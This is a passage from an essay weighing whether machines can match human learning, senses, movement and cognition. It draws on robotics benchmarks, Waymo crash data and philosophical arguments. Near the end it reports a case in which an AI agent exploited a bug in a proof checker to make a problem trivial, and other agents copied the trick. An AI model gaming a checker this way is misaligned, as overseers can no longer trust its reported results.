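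The post cites an experiment in which people normally finished a simple video game in under 2 minutes. When the experimenters disguised objects such as ladders and monsters, players took over 20 minutes. Prior knowledge thus made people at least ten times faster at this game.

Some of that knowledge could come from evolution, but the genome is too small to store either a list of the brain's connections or a trained network. Five trillion parameters at one byte each would take over 6,000 times its capacity. Patel concludes that evolution more probably supplied good learning rules and goals. The LessWrong post largely supports this view. It says that "evolution" leaves the question unanswered unless one can name what the genes provide, and it suggests candidates such as curiosity and the ability to plan with a mental model of the world.

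A small genome could still save a great deal of data, because a short rule can replace many examples. In one experiment the post describes, researchers first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid-based simulations, each with its own hidden rule, and then on ordinary text. The model learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation, and the patterns helped more than first training on ten times as much ordinary web text. So useful habits of learning do not have to come from language, though the ones learned here saved only a modest amount of data.

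Machines can also learn from few real examples by practising on simulated ones. The post's example is EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did very badly on others, especially those that require long exploration before any reward, and scored 100 in one game where people score nearly 70,000.

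Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objected to several of these points in the comments. He thinks imagined practice should count when programs are compared with people. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, played 40 million games against itself, and Byrnes would count them all even if most had taken place in the program's own model. A person who replays a game mentally is not paying attention to anything else, so human rehearsal takes the place of new experience. This seems right for explaining how people learn so much in a lifetime, but only real attempts matter if the aim is to build a robot that breaks few dishes while it learns.

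Byrnes agrees that teenagers bring earlier experience to driving, but he denies that this explains the difference. If it did, engineers could give a general learning program 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours in a car, and it would drive. Nobody has such a program. The post's author partly agreed, replying that a few ideas are still missing and that the computers in cars are too small for the networks this would need. They still disagree about what is missing. Byrnes thinks it is a new kind of algorithm, which might train a human-level mind on a single gaming graphics card. The post's author thinks it is a combination of known techniques that would need at least a thousand times as much computing.

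### The evidence from blind and deafblind people

Words are a tiny part of what a child takes in. The LessWrong post estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits in the first 12 years:

10⁶ nerve fibres × 10 bits a second × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ seconds

The factor of 1.2 allows for the second eye, which sees mostly the same things as the first. A training text of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at 4 bits per token. By this count the child receives 15 times as much information as the model, so the child does not learn from less raw data.

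Byrnes replied that people who are blind from birth or deafblind are about as intelligent and competent as everyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. He estimates that more than 99 percent of sensory data is visual. By that estimate, a blind child receives less than a sixth as much information as the text contains. Patel makes the same argument about deaf people who communicate by signing and reading, since they take in fewer words than hearing people.

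Neither cites a study, and deafblindness often comes with illnesses that complicate any comparison. But it is hard to dispute that blind children can become intelligent without a vast stream of images. This does not show that words are enough, because a blind child also handles objects, moves around, gets answers to questions and can choose what to explore next. These experiences may teach far more per bit than passive video or text.

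### Learning after training

Patel's other reply to the argument from evolution is that trained models still learn new skills slowly. Even if the first trillions of tokens only make up for evolution and childhood, a model trained on them should then learn like an educated adult. Instead, Patel reports, developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and mark answers, even for tasks such as polishing a document. The models may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

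The LessWrong post points to cases where models learn quickly. For example, a leading model can use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its instructions once. Models can do this and still need far more training data than people, because the two kinds of learning are different. A model's parameters stay the same while it is in service, so what it has just read affects only its current calculations, and it loses the skill when that text is no longer in its input. To make the skill last, developers have to change the parameters through further training, which takes many examples.

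Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge during use. People do it all the time. According to Olin-Ammentorp, the brain forms short-term memories within seconds, combines them with older knowledge during sleep, and builds physical skills over days or months. It also changes mainly the regions involved in an experience, whereas standard training adjusts every parameter in a model. He knew of no method that lets a large language model choose a small set of parameters to update and still learn well.

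*Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, in The Indian Express, describes a design for machines that keep learning, proposed by the researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. One part would learn by observing, another would learn by acting, and a third would monitor the learning and determine when to use each. At present, engineers do the third part's job when they notice that a model is failing, collect new data and retrain it.

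### The energy cost of learning

Brains use less energy than machines to learn, though some machines use less to write. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's 100 watts as energy used for learning, because the body gathers the experience. Over 25 years that comes to about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. The largest models have over a hundred times as many parameters, and training can take thousands of megawatt-hours. One thousand megawatt-hours would sustain about 46 people for 25 years.

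The brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, so counting only the brain would make the human figure even lower. But a model is trained once for all its copies. If training uses a billion watt-hours and there are a million copies, that comes to one kilowatt-hour each, which a human body uses in ten hours.

Learning from less data would not necessarily save energy. If a model needed a thousandth of the data and did the same work on each token, its training would take a thousandth of the energy. But today's methods mostly save data by training larger models, or several models at once, on the same text repeatedly. According to the LessWrong post, most future savings are also likely to need more computing per example. Machines could therefore get closer to resource parity in data while getting further from it in energy.

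### What would show that the gap is closing?

Higher test scores are weak evidence of more efficient learning, because developers can raise them by adding data. Patel thinks added data accounts for most recent progress. A better sign would be a model that trained on no more than 100 million words, counting repeats, and matched people at forming questions and everyday knowledge as well as common grammar. Researchers could also repeat Frank's experiment with new training methods. An exponent well above 1, with later words needing fewer examples, would mean that a machine had begun to learn as children appear to. The natural test of continual learning is whether a deployed model can master a new job from the examples a new employee gets, and retain it a month later without losing older skills.

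With b at 0.32, halving the avoidable loss that comes from limited data takes nearly nine times as much data. A method that cut all data needs tenfold would help once, but the next halving would still take nearly nine times as much. A method that raised b would reduce the extra data needed for every later halving. Investors are funding attempts at larger gains. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million, and that the founder of Core Automation wants models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data. Even with a hundredfold saving, Llama 3 would still need 750 to 1,500 times as many words as a child.

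Trained models can be copied cheaply, so the gap matters less wherever many people need the same skill. Once more than 150,000 copies of Llama 3 are running, its training data amounts to fewer words per copy than a child encounters by the age of 13. Patel accepts that developers can be very inefficient at teaching models common office tasks and still make money, and the LessWrong post predicts rapid automation even if models remain 100 times less efficient than people.

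Copying does not help when the examples do not exist. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the text on the web grows by 3 percent a year, while the computing power developers use for training quadruples each year. The shortage is worse in specialised work. A hospital may have treated only 40 patients with a rare disease. A model can read all 40 records at once and compare them with what it has already learned about medicine, which may be enough for a good diagnosis. But if treating the disease takes a skill that nobody has written down, a junior doctor may learn it from those 40 patients, while a model that needs thousands of examples cannot.

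## Can machines match human senses and movement?

People can't explain how they perform most bodily skills, such as catching a ball or buttoning a shirt, so a machine can't learn them from a description. Wilczek nevertheless thought engineers would match human senses and movement fairly easily. He said in his talk that the body's ways of sensing and moving "by no means approach physical limits", and that he could see clear ways to build better ones.

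### Eyes, ears and skin

Wilczek took his examples mainly from vision. The eye responds to a narrow band of wavelengths and reduces them to three crude averages, one for each type of colour-detecting cell. People also can't see polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Engineers already make cameras that detect all of this. Typical figures for three senses show a similar advantage in range:

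| Sensor | Range | Finest detail | Receptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | Wavelengths of 380 to 700 nanometres | 1/60 of a degree, at the centre of view | About 100 million |
| Camera | Ultraviolet to infrared, with suitable sensors | Depends on the lens | 50 million pixels in many phones |
| Ear | 20 to 20,000 vibrations a second | Pitch differences of about 0.3 percent | About 3,500 inner hair cells |
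| Microphone | Up to 100,000 vibrations a second or more | Finer pitch differences, given a long enough recording | One membrane |
| Fingertip | Pressure, vibration, temperature and pain | Two points 1 to 2 millimetres apart | About 240 touch fibres per square centimetre |
| Gel pad with a camera behind it | Pressure and shape | A few hundredths of a millimetre | The camera's pixels |

But in sensitivity and fine detail, human senses come closer to physical limits than Wilczek suggested. A single photon can trigger a light-detecting cell in the eye, and the faintest audible sounds move the eardrum by less than the width of an atom. The finest angle a lens can resolve, in radians, is about

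θ = 1.22 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the opening. For green light and a pupil 3 millimetres wide, this gives 1/78 of a degree, only slightly finer than the 1/60 that the eye achieves. A phone's main lens is also just a few millimetres wide, so it has no great advantage in detail. It does record the whole picture sharply, whereas the eye sees sharply only near the centre. To see much finer detail, a machine needs a bigger lens, which is easy to attach.

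Machines are furthest behind in touch. Gel pads can detect finer texture than a fingertip can, but they cover only a few square centimetres, whereas human skin covers nearly two square metres, stretches over every joint and heals when cut. The Californian company Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that its humanoid robots have touch sensors in their fingertips and cameras in their palms. No robot yet has skin as extensive and durable as a person's, though Wilczek may be right that a robot's skin could just as well be plastic as flesh.

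### Muscles and motors

Electric motors are more powerful for their weight than muscles. Muscle can produce a few hundred watts per kilogram in a short burst, while the best motors produce more than ten times as much and can sustain that output for hours. Motors are also more precise. An industrial arm returns to the same position to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, whereas even a surgeon's hand trembles by roughly a tenth of a millimetre.

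Muscles have the advantage in compliance, which means giving way when something pushes back. A motor gets its power from spinning fast, but an arm needs strong, slow movements, so engineers put gears between them. Gears that slow the motor by a factor of N multiply its turning force by N. But anything that pushes on the arm must spin the motor N times as fast as the joint turns, and the gears also multiply the motor's resistance by N. The motor's inertia, its resistance to a change of speed, therefore feels larger by

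N × N = N²

When a robot arm's motor is geared down 100 to 1, it feels 10,000 times as heavy to turn from the arm's side, so the arm is rigid when it bumps into a table or a person. At 6 to 1, the factor is only 36, but the motor must be much larger to produce the same force. Engineers can also add springs, or measure the force on the arm and make the motor yield. Muscles pull through springy tendons, and a person can stiffen a joint by tensing the muscles on both sides of it, or loosen it by relaxing them.

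Endurance depends on the energy supply. A plugged-in motor can run for years, but humanoid robots typically need recharging after a few hours. A kilogram of lithium battery stores about 0.25 kilowatt-hours, and a motor can turn about 90 percent of that into work. A kilogram of body fat stores about 10 kilowatt-hours, and muscles turn about a quarter of that into work, so fat yields about 11 times as much work per kilogram.

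### What people can do with robot arms

People can test whether a robot's hardware is good enough for a task by controlling the robot themselves. *RoboDojo* (2026) did this on three kinds of two-armed robot with 18 tasks, including plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and packing a backpack. Expert operators moved a matching pair of arms, whose movements the robot's arms copied, and succeeded in every trial. The best of ten neural networks trained to control the same arms succeeded in 12.8 percent. The hardware was therefore good enough for all 18 tasks, but the networks lacked the skill to use it.

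The operators may have watched the robots directly rather than through the cameras, so their success is better evidence about the arms than about the cameras. In a simulated version of the test, operators using virtual-reality equipment completed 76 percent of trials, while the best model completed 8.8 percent.

The models were also slow. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four of them on moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. With failures counted as lost time, the best model took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the same arm.

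In his chapter, Wilczek expected the main difficulty to be passing information between the parts and the processor quickly enough. Robot models can now tolerate some delay by planning ahead. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a model that plans 50 movements at a time, about a second's worth on most of their robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a newer plan. They trained the model to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, about as long as a person takes to react to something they see.

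Unfamiliar surroundings are a bigger problem. When *RoboDojo* changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects in the simulation, the top-ranked model's score on one group of tasks fell from 22 to 1.6 out of 100. The virtual cameras worked as well as before, but the model could no longer use the images well.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving around. The idea that what people find easy is often hard to engineer, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox.

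Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are therefore much better adapted to catching a ball than to doing algebra. The older skills feel easy because people use them unconsciously, which also makes them hard to describe to a programmer. Algebra feels harder but is easier to program because its steps are few and explicit.

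However, the age of a skill does not reliably predict how hard it is to engineer. Animals recognised objects long before anyone spoke, yet machines matched people at naming the objects in photographs years before they could hold a good conversation. The paradox may also arise partly because people notice tasks that are easy for them and hard for machines, or the reverse, but seldom remark on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices.

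Another explanation is that machines have had far less data on movement than on language. The web contains trillions of words, but few records of what forces a hand applies when it folds a towel. The training data for *RoboDojo*'s 18 real tasks totalled 18 hours. More data does help. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure's robots completed 56 percent of household trials after training on a large collection of human behaviour, and 9 percent without that collection but with the same other training.

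The two explanations are compatible, since people may have written so little about these skills because they perform them unconsciously. But forecasts depend on which explanation matters more. If the main problem is missing data, companies can pay to collect it, and nobody has to repeat hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

Mistakes in physical work are also often hard to undo, a difficulty unrelated to evolution. A programmer's AI assistant can reverse a bad edit and try again, but a robot can't restore a glass it has broken. A robot that performs each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and cannot recover from errors, will complete a 20-step task only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰).

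### Demonstrations and measured trials

In June 2026, a household robot in a model apartment in Wuhan fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes (Shen and Du, 2026, *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*). The demonstration shows that the robot can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. Even a robot that succeeds only 13 percent of the time needs, on average, about eight attempts to produce a film of a flawless run.

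In the widest measured trial, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robots at 124 real sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, in September and October 2026. At each site, a staff member set a task using whatever objects were there, and two AI systems attempted it in turn without practice. The staff did not know which system was which. No system completed more than 13 percent of its trials in any of six kinds of task. Success was 30.7 percent on the easier tasks but 0.4 percent on those staff had rated hardest.

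Practice made a large difference in another part of the trial, where Nguyen and colleagues trained robot models on 100 demonstrations of each task, which people had recorded with the same robot at the test site. The best model completed 93.6 percent of trials on a two-armed robot, but no model completed any of the five tasks on a walking humanoid. Robots are therefore close to matching people at some rehearsed jobs on a fixed bench, but still far from matching them at improvised work around a house.

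Figure's 56 percent success rate lies between these results. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, they could recover from mistakes without direct human help. But they had practised these three chores elsewhere, and Figure ran the trial itself. A household would want a much higher rate, since a robot that fails at nearly half its chores needs someone to watch it.

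It is harder to tell how new a task is for a robot. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, reported that a pair of industrial arms folded T-shirts with 80 percent success, although the company had no folding data for that robot. Skilled operators did about as well on their first attempts with the same arms. In another test, the model loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, but only when a person talked it through each step. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data contained a film of a different robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is a very similar task.

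Factories suit robots better. Five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, most of them repeating fixed movements. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or about one every 50 seconds. But the work was narrow, and BMW added safety barriers. The operating hours also don't show how long the robot worked without human help. 1X, which is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, offers remote supervision by a human expert for tasks that are difficult for the robot.

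Progress has been very fast since the summer. A model from Manifold AI now leads the simulated *RoboDojo* tests with a success rate of 36 percent, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). That is four times the best result in July and nearly half the human rate. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that ranks robot models, reports that the top system's odds of beating a 2024 model have doubled about every five weeks since September, compared with every five months before that.

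The top system in that ranking is a general language model, GPT-6.2 Astra. On real robots, it finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a leading test, taking about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground calculates that if the recent pace lasts another year, the best system will finish nine in ten, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection is weak because it rests on less than three months of data, and much of the gain came from two models that appeared within eight days. Even so, a robot's failure at a task in 2026 is poor evidence that robots will still fail at it in 2028.

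### Driverless cars

After Wilczek's talk in 2019, the political scientist Robert Axelrod said that autonomous vehicles were already ten times better than people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called this "way off base". Axelrod then predicted only that they would become at least 1.2 times better, good enough for an insurer to prefer them to a teenage driver.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, compared human drivers with cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, using 50 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate,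 according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles to June 2026, or over 13 million hours of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour, though remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. The human figure includes a correction of 32 percent for crashes that people don't report. Without it, Waymo would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes.

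A greater limitation is that the comparison leaves out motorways, covers cities with almost no snow, and does not control for the time of day. According to the Arizona news report *Data*, Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars deal with roadworks. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also cites critics who say that the average human driver may be distracted or in an old car. Waymo would compare less favourably with alert drivers in new cars that have automatic emergency braking. But in ordinary city driving, it has task parity with the average driver and is probably better.

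Self-driving cars are ahead of household robots partly because driving requires so few kinds of movement. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake while avoiding contact with other objects, whereas a household robot constantly has to handle objects that bend, slip or break in different ways. Waymo's cars have laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, which supports Wilczek's point that engineers can easily add senses that people lack.

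### Does intelligence have to come from contact with the world?

Wilczek thought that AI most lacked the ability to learn from the world. People learn to walk, speak and see in three dimensions by acting and getting feedback. He expected machines to need some way of sensing their surroundings to reach a high level of general intelligence efficiently.

For abstract work, the record of language models is evidence against this. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by a system with no physical experience of fluids. Such models learn mainly from text, though people with bodies wrote most of it, so the models benefit indirectly from human experience. Developers also train them by letting them run programs and check the results, which is a form of interaction, but with a computer.

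More surprisingly, learning from text also helps with movement. Nguyen and colleagues compared general language models with specialised robot models in 901 paired trials. The language models got further in 394 trials, the robot models got further in 265, and the rest were ties. Playground found that language models that are better at programming are usually better at controlling robots, which they do by writing code. The two newest leaders control robots much better than their programming scores predict, and Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically for robots.

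Simulated contact can also replace some real contact. Figure trained the lowest level of its humanoid's control system entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Conditions varied between environments, so the controller had to learn movements that would work in a wide range of conditions, including those a real robot faces. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from videos of people doing so, with no practice of their own.

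Wilczek's claim is more plausible for skilled handling of objects. When Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 without records of robots' own earlier attempts, it did worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, especially in speed. Simulators still represent cloth, liquids and the grip of a finger less accurately than a walking body, so robots will probably need real-world practice longest for the work that people do with their hands.

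## Is there anything a machine could never match?

If machines could never match people at some kind of cognitive work, natural intelligence would have a permanent advantage too, and half of Wilczek's claim would be false. He rules this out by arguing that mind arises from matter, and that physicists have tested the laws of matter at far more extreme temperatures and densities than those inside a skull. He concluded in his talk that "an engineered entity could do anything that a human can do".

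To show that the entity could be a digital computer, the argument needs the further premise that a computer can calculate the physics of a brain accurately enough. Bishop's *On “Artificial Stupidity”* sets out the usual reasoning that if computers can model the brain adequately, programmers should be able to make them behave as minds do. The premise is plausible because neurons are noisy, so a brain can hardly depend on the distant decimal places that a computer drops.

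The argument also doesn't show that such an entity would be practical to build. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms. Storing one byte about each would take about 56 billion installations the size of Google's largest, which has 1.77 million gigabytes of fast memory. Nobody thinks a useful simulation needs every atom, but working out how much detail it can omit requires neurobiology as well as physics.

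Whether non-biological intelligence is possible is partly a philosophical question and partly a technical one. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats it as purely philosophical, but several arguments against the possibility imply that machines will fail at particular things, and the events of 2026 are evidence about some of those predictions.

### Can a program have mathematical insight?

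In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human insight is not computable, so no program could reproduce it. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let F be a set of axioms and mechanical rules that is rich enough for arithmetic, and suppose F is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Penrose's argument then runs:

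1. Suppose some program F captures everything a mathematician can come to know by insight.
2. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and therefore that G is true.
3. F cannot prove G.
4. So the mathematician knows something that F does not capture, which contradicts the first step.

The weak point is step 2. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But a program that reproduced a human mind would be far too complicated to check by inspection, and since people make mistakes, it might well be inconsistent. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman both doubted arguments that assume human infallibility.

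The recent successes of AI in mathematics suggest that a machine can do a great deal of first-rate mathematics without non-computable insight, if such insight exists. They do not refute Penrose, because a formal system can prove any theorem that a proof checker accepts.

Even if Penrose were right, natural intelligence would not necessarily have a permanent advantage. He thinks the brain exploits physics nobody yet understands, and engineers might learn to exploit it too. *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* builds on his argument and proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with human-level general ability, would need non-computable physical processes. Wilczek would then be wrong that known physics is enough, but still right about engineered entities.

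### Do understanding and feeling add any ability?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described an English speaker in a room who answers letters in Chinese by looking up the characters' shapes in a rulebook. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but the person does not understand them. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely because it runs the right program.

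The best-known reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and notes, just as a brain can understand English although none of its neurons does. Searle answered that the person could learn the rulebook by heart and would still not understand Chinese. Intuitions about this are hard to trust because the scale is so far outside human experience. A language model with 32 billion parameters does about 64 billion calculations for each token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A person who did one calculation a second, without sleeping, would take about 2,000 years to produce a single token.

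This dispute does not affect the question of ability, however. Searle assumes that the replies are as good as a native speaker's, so he grants equal performance on the task. He also believed that brains are machines, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could understand.

Arguments that machines cannot feel have the same limitation unless they also connect feeling with ability. Stewart makes that connection in *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024). He concedes that AI may become more capable than people on almost every measure, but argues that it will never feel pain or love because it will never have a central nervous system, which has to grow biologically. Without those feelings, he thinks, it cannot fully appreciate what its actions do to others, and any ethics it develops will be unreliable. He compares a machine that imitates empathy to a psychopath,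 and warns that it could stop behaving lovingly as soon as it calculated that something else was better.

Wilczek's argument counts against the claim about nervous systems. If they are matter, engineers could in principle build or grow one, and Cortical Labs already grows human neurons for its computers. Feeling and judgment are also less closely connected than Stewart suggests. A midwife who has never given birth can judge well when a patient needs pain relief, and people with ordinary feelings have often been cruel. The comparison with psychopaths does show that imitated concern can be dangerous. But people can investigate whether a machine reliably behaves well without first settling whether it feels anything.

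At Wilczek's talk, the novelist Ian McEwan asked about the chances of making a self-conscious machine. Wilczek replied that most physicists consider consciousness an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own. If so, a machine loses no ability by lacking it. Even if consciousness does affect what people do, those effects are physical events, and a machine that produced the same effects would have the same ability, conscious or not. But Wilczek allowed that a machine might need to mimic people fairly accurately if its purpose was to model what they think and experience.

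### Can only living things find new uses for objects?

An affordance is an opportunity that an object or situation offers to an agent with a particular goal. A screwdriver affords driving screws, but also opening a paint tin or wedging a door, and nobody could list all its uses. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, conclude that algorithms cannot deal with affordances and that only organisms can exploit new ones. If they are right, no machine equivalent to a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, could achieve AGI. They accept that such machines might still acquire impressive and quite general abilities.

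*Emergence of Organisms* gives an example of an affordance that nobody could have listed. Some robots sweep a floor that has bumps near their charging sockets. One robot hits an obstacle, which dents its aluminium body in exactly the right place to fit the bumps. The dent, which no programmer planned for, lets the robot reach the sockets sooner.

The argument goes wrong because "no algorithm can find a new use" doesn't follow from "nobody can list every use". Nobody can list every English sentence either, but a program can write new ones because it generates them instead of choosing from a list. A program can also try things out and keep whatever serves its goal. In *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020), a robot explored its surroundings and in most runs ended up with 12 affordances, only three of which its designers had expected. *Understanding Tool Discovery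 and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023) describes a simulated agent that learned to use one tool to reach vertically and another to reach horizontally. When it had to reach in both directions to get a reward, it combined the tools.

The designers of these tiny worlds had chosen what the agents could perceive and do, so one could object that the new uses were already implicit in the design. That objection is harder to make about a case from 2026 that Genewein and colleagues describe. Experimenters asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. This was cheating, but it was also a new use for a proof checker that the experimenters had certainly not anticipated.

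Roli and colleagues also hold that an organism's actions come from its own internal organisation, and that no AI agent has one. The LessWrong forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* includes the reply that a language model has an internal history of this kind in its trained parameters and in the text it is working on.

A later version of the argument focuses on where goals come from. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that organisms can set their own goals because they continually manufacture themselves, which algorithms do not. *Naturalizing relevance realization* adds that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism picks out what matters to it. Today's machines do differ from organisms in this way, since people set their goals and maintain their hardware. But a machine can pursue a goal very well without having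 chosen it. And if setting one's own goals depends on self-manufacture, a machine that built and repaired itself could do it too. Wilczek expects engineers to make such machines eventually, so on his view this advantage would also be temporary.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that cognition may be a form of computation. They deny that anyone could build a human-like mind by training it on data, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They offer a mathematical proof that the task is intractable, which means that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, for example, a computer that does a billion steps a second needs 40 trillion years when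 n is only 100.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer who can use any learning method and has perfect data: pairs of situations and the behaviour that people showed in them. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, for which

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance of guessing correctly, and ε(n) is a small margin above that chance. If a person might do either of two things out of a hundred possible behaviours, guessing works 2 percent of the time, and the program needs to do only slightly better. The engineer doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as the chance of finding one is not negligible.

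The proof relies on another problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The task is to examine pairs, each made up of a string of bits and a single bit, and determine whether a short, fast program can predict the single bit perfectly or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. If a fast method for learning human behaviour existed, one could run it on these pairs several times and test the resulting programs on new pairs. If any program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist, and if none did, a perfect program almost certainly would not exist. The learning method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations.

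However, the pairs in Hirahara's problem have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof requires the learning method to handle every pattern a computer could efficiently generate, including patterns designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. The proof thus shows that no method learns everything, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern. To show the mistake, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with the recognition of pictures in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The same mathematics would then prove that task intractable, although neural networks mastered it years ago, and would even prove that no machine could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

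Guerzhoy doubts one possible defence of the proof, that human behaviour includes the unlearnable patterns because people can carry out any algorithm. He argues that people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations, and that learning becomes easier if the training data include those written steps. He concludes only that the proof does not rule out AGI, and does not claim to have shown that AGI is possible.

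Children provide another reason for doubt. Every child learns to behave as people do from limited experience, so at least one physical process can learn human behaviour in a reasonable time. Children start with helpful tendencies that evolution found by trial and error. Engineers can use trial and error too, and they can also study what evolution produced, which counts against the objection that finding those tendencies is the intractable part.

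Proving theorems is a useful comparison. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that finding proofs is inherently difficult because the general problem, which has infinitely many instances, is provably hard. Yet mathematicians regularly find proofs, and machines now do too, because the theorems that interest people are not the hardest cases.

### The abstraction barrier

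Perhaps machines can learn everything people already know but cannot form new concepts. This idea grew out of an argument about consciousness. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that no physical process is a computation in itself. Voltages in a chip vary continuously, and they represent 0s and 1s only because someone has decided which voltages count as which. Lerchner calls whoever decides this a mapmaker, thinks a mapmaker must have experiences, and concludes that computation cannot create experience because it depends on it.

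Lerchner adds that an artificial system could still be conscious because of its physical make-up, but never because of its program. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stresses that his main target is machine consciousness, not the computational theory of how brains think. But Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, extend his argument from consciousness to ability. They hypothesize an "abstraction barrier" that prevents systems trained mainly on human work from getting beyond human concepts. This extension also assumes that only a being with experiences can form a new concept, or at least that training on text does not teach a machine how to form one.

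They support this claim with a thought experiment. Imagine that developers trained a modern language model on as much text as now, but that the only science in it dated from before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. That is probably true, but no single person from that period would have managed it either. It took many generations of people with telescopes and laboratories. A fairer test would let a large group of models run experiments and build on one another's results for the equivalent of several centuries.

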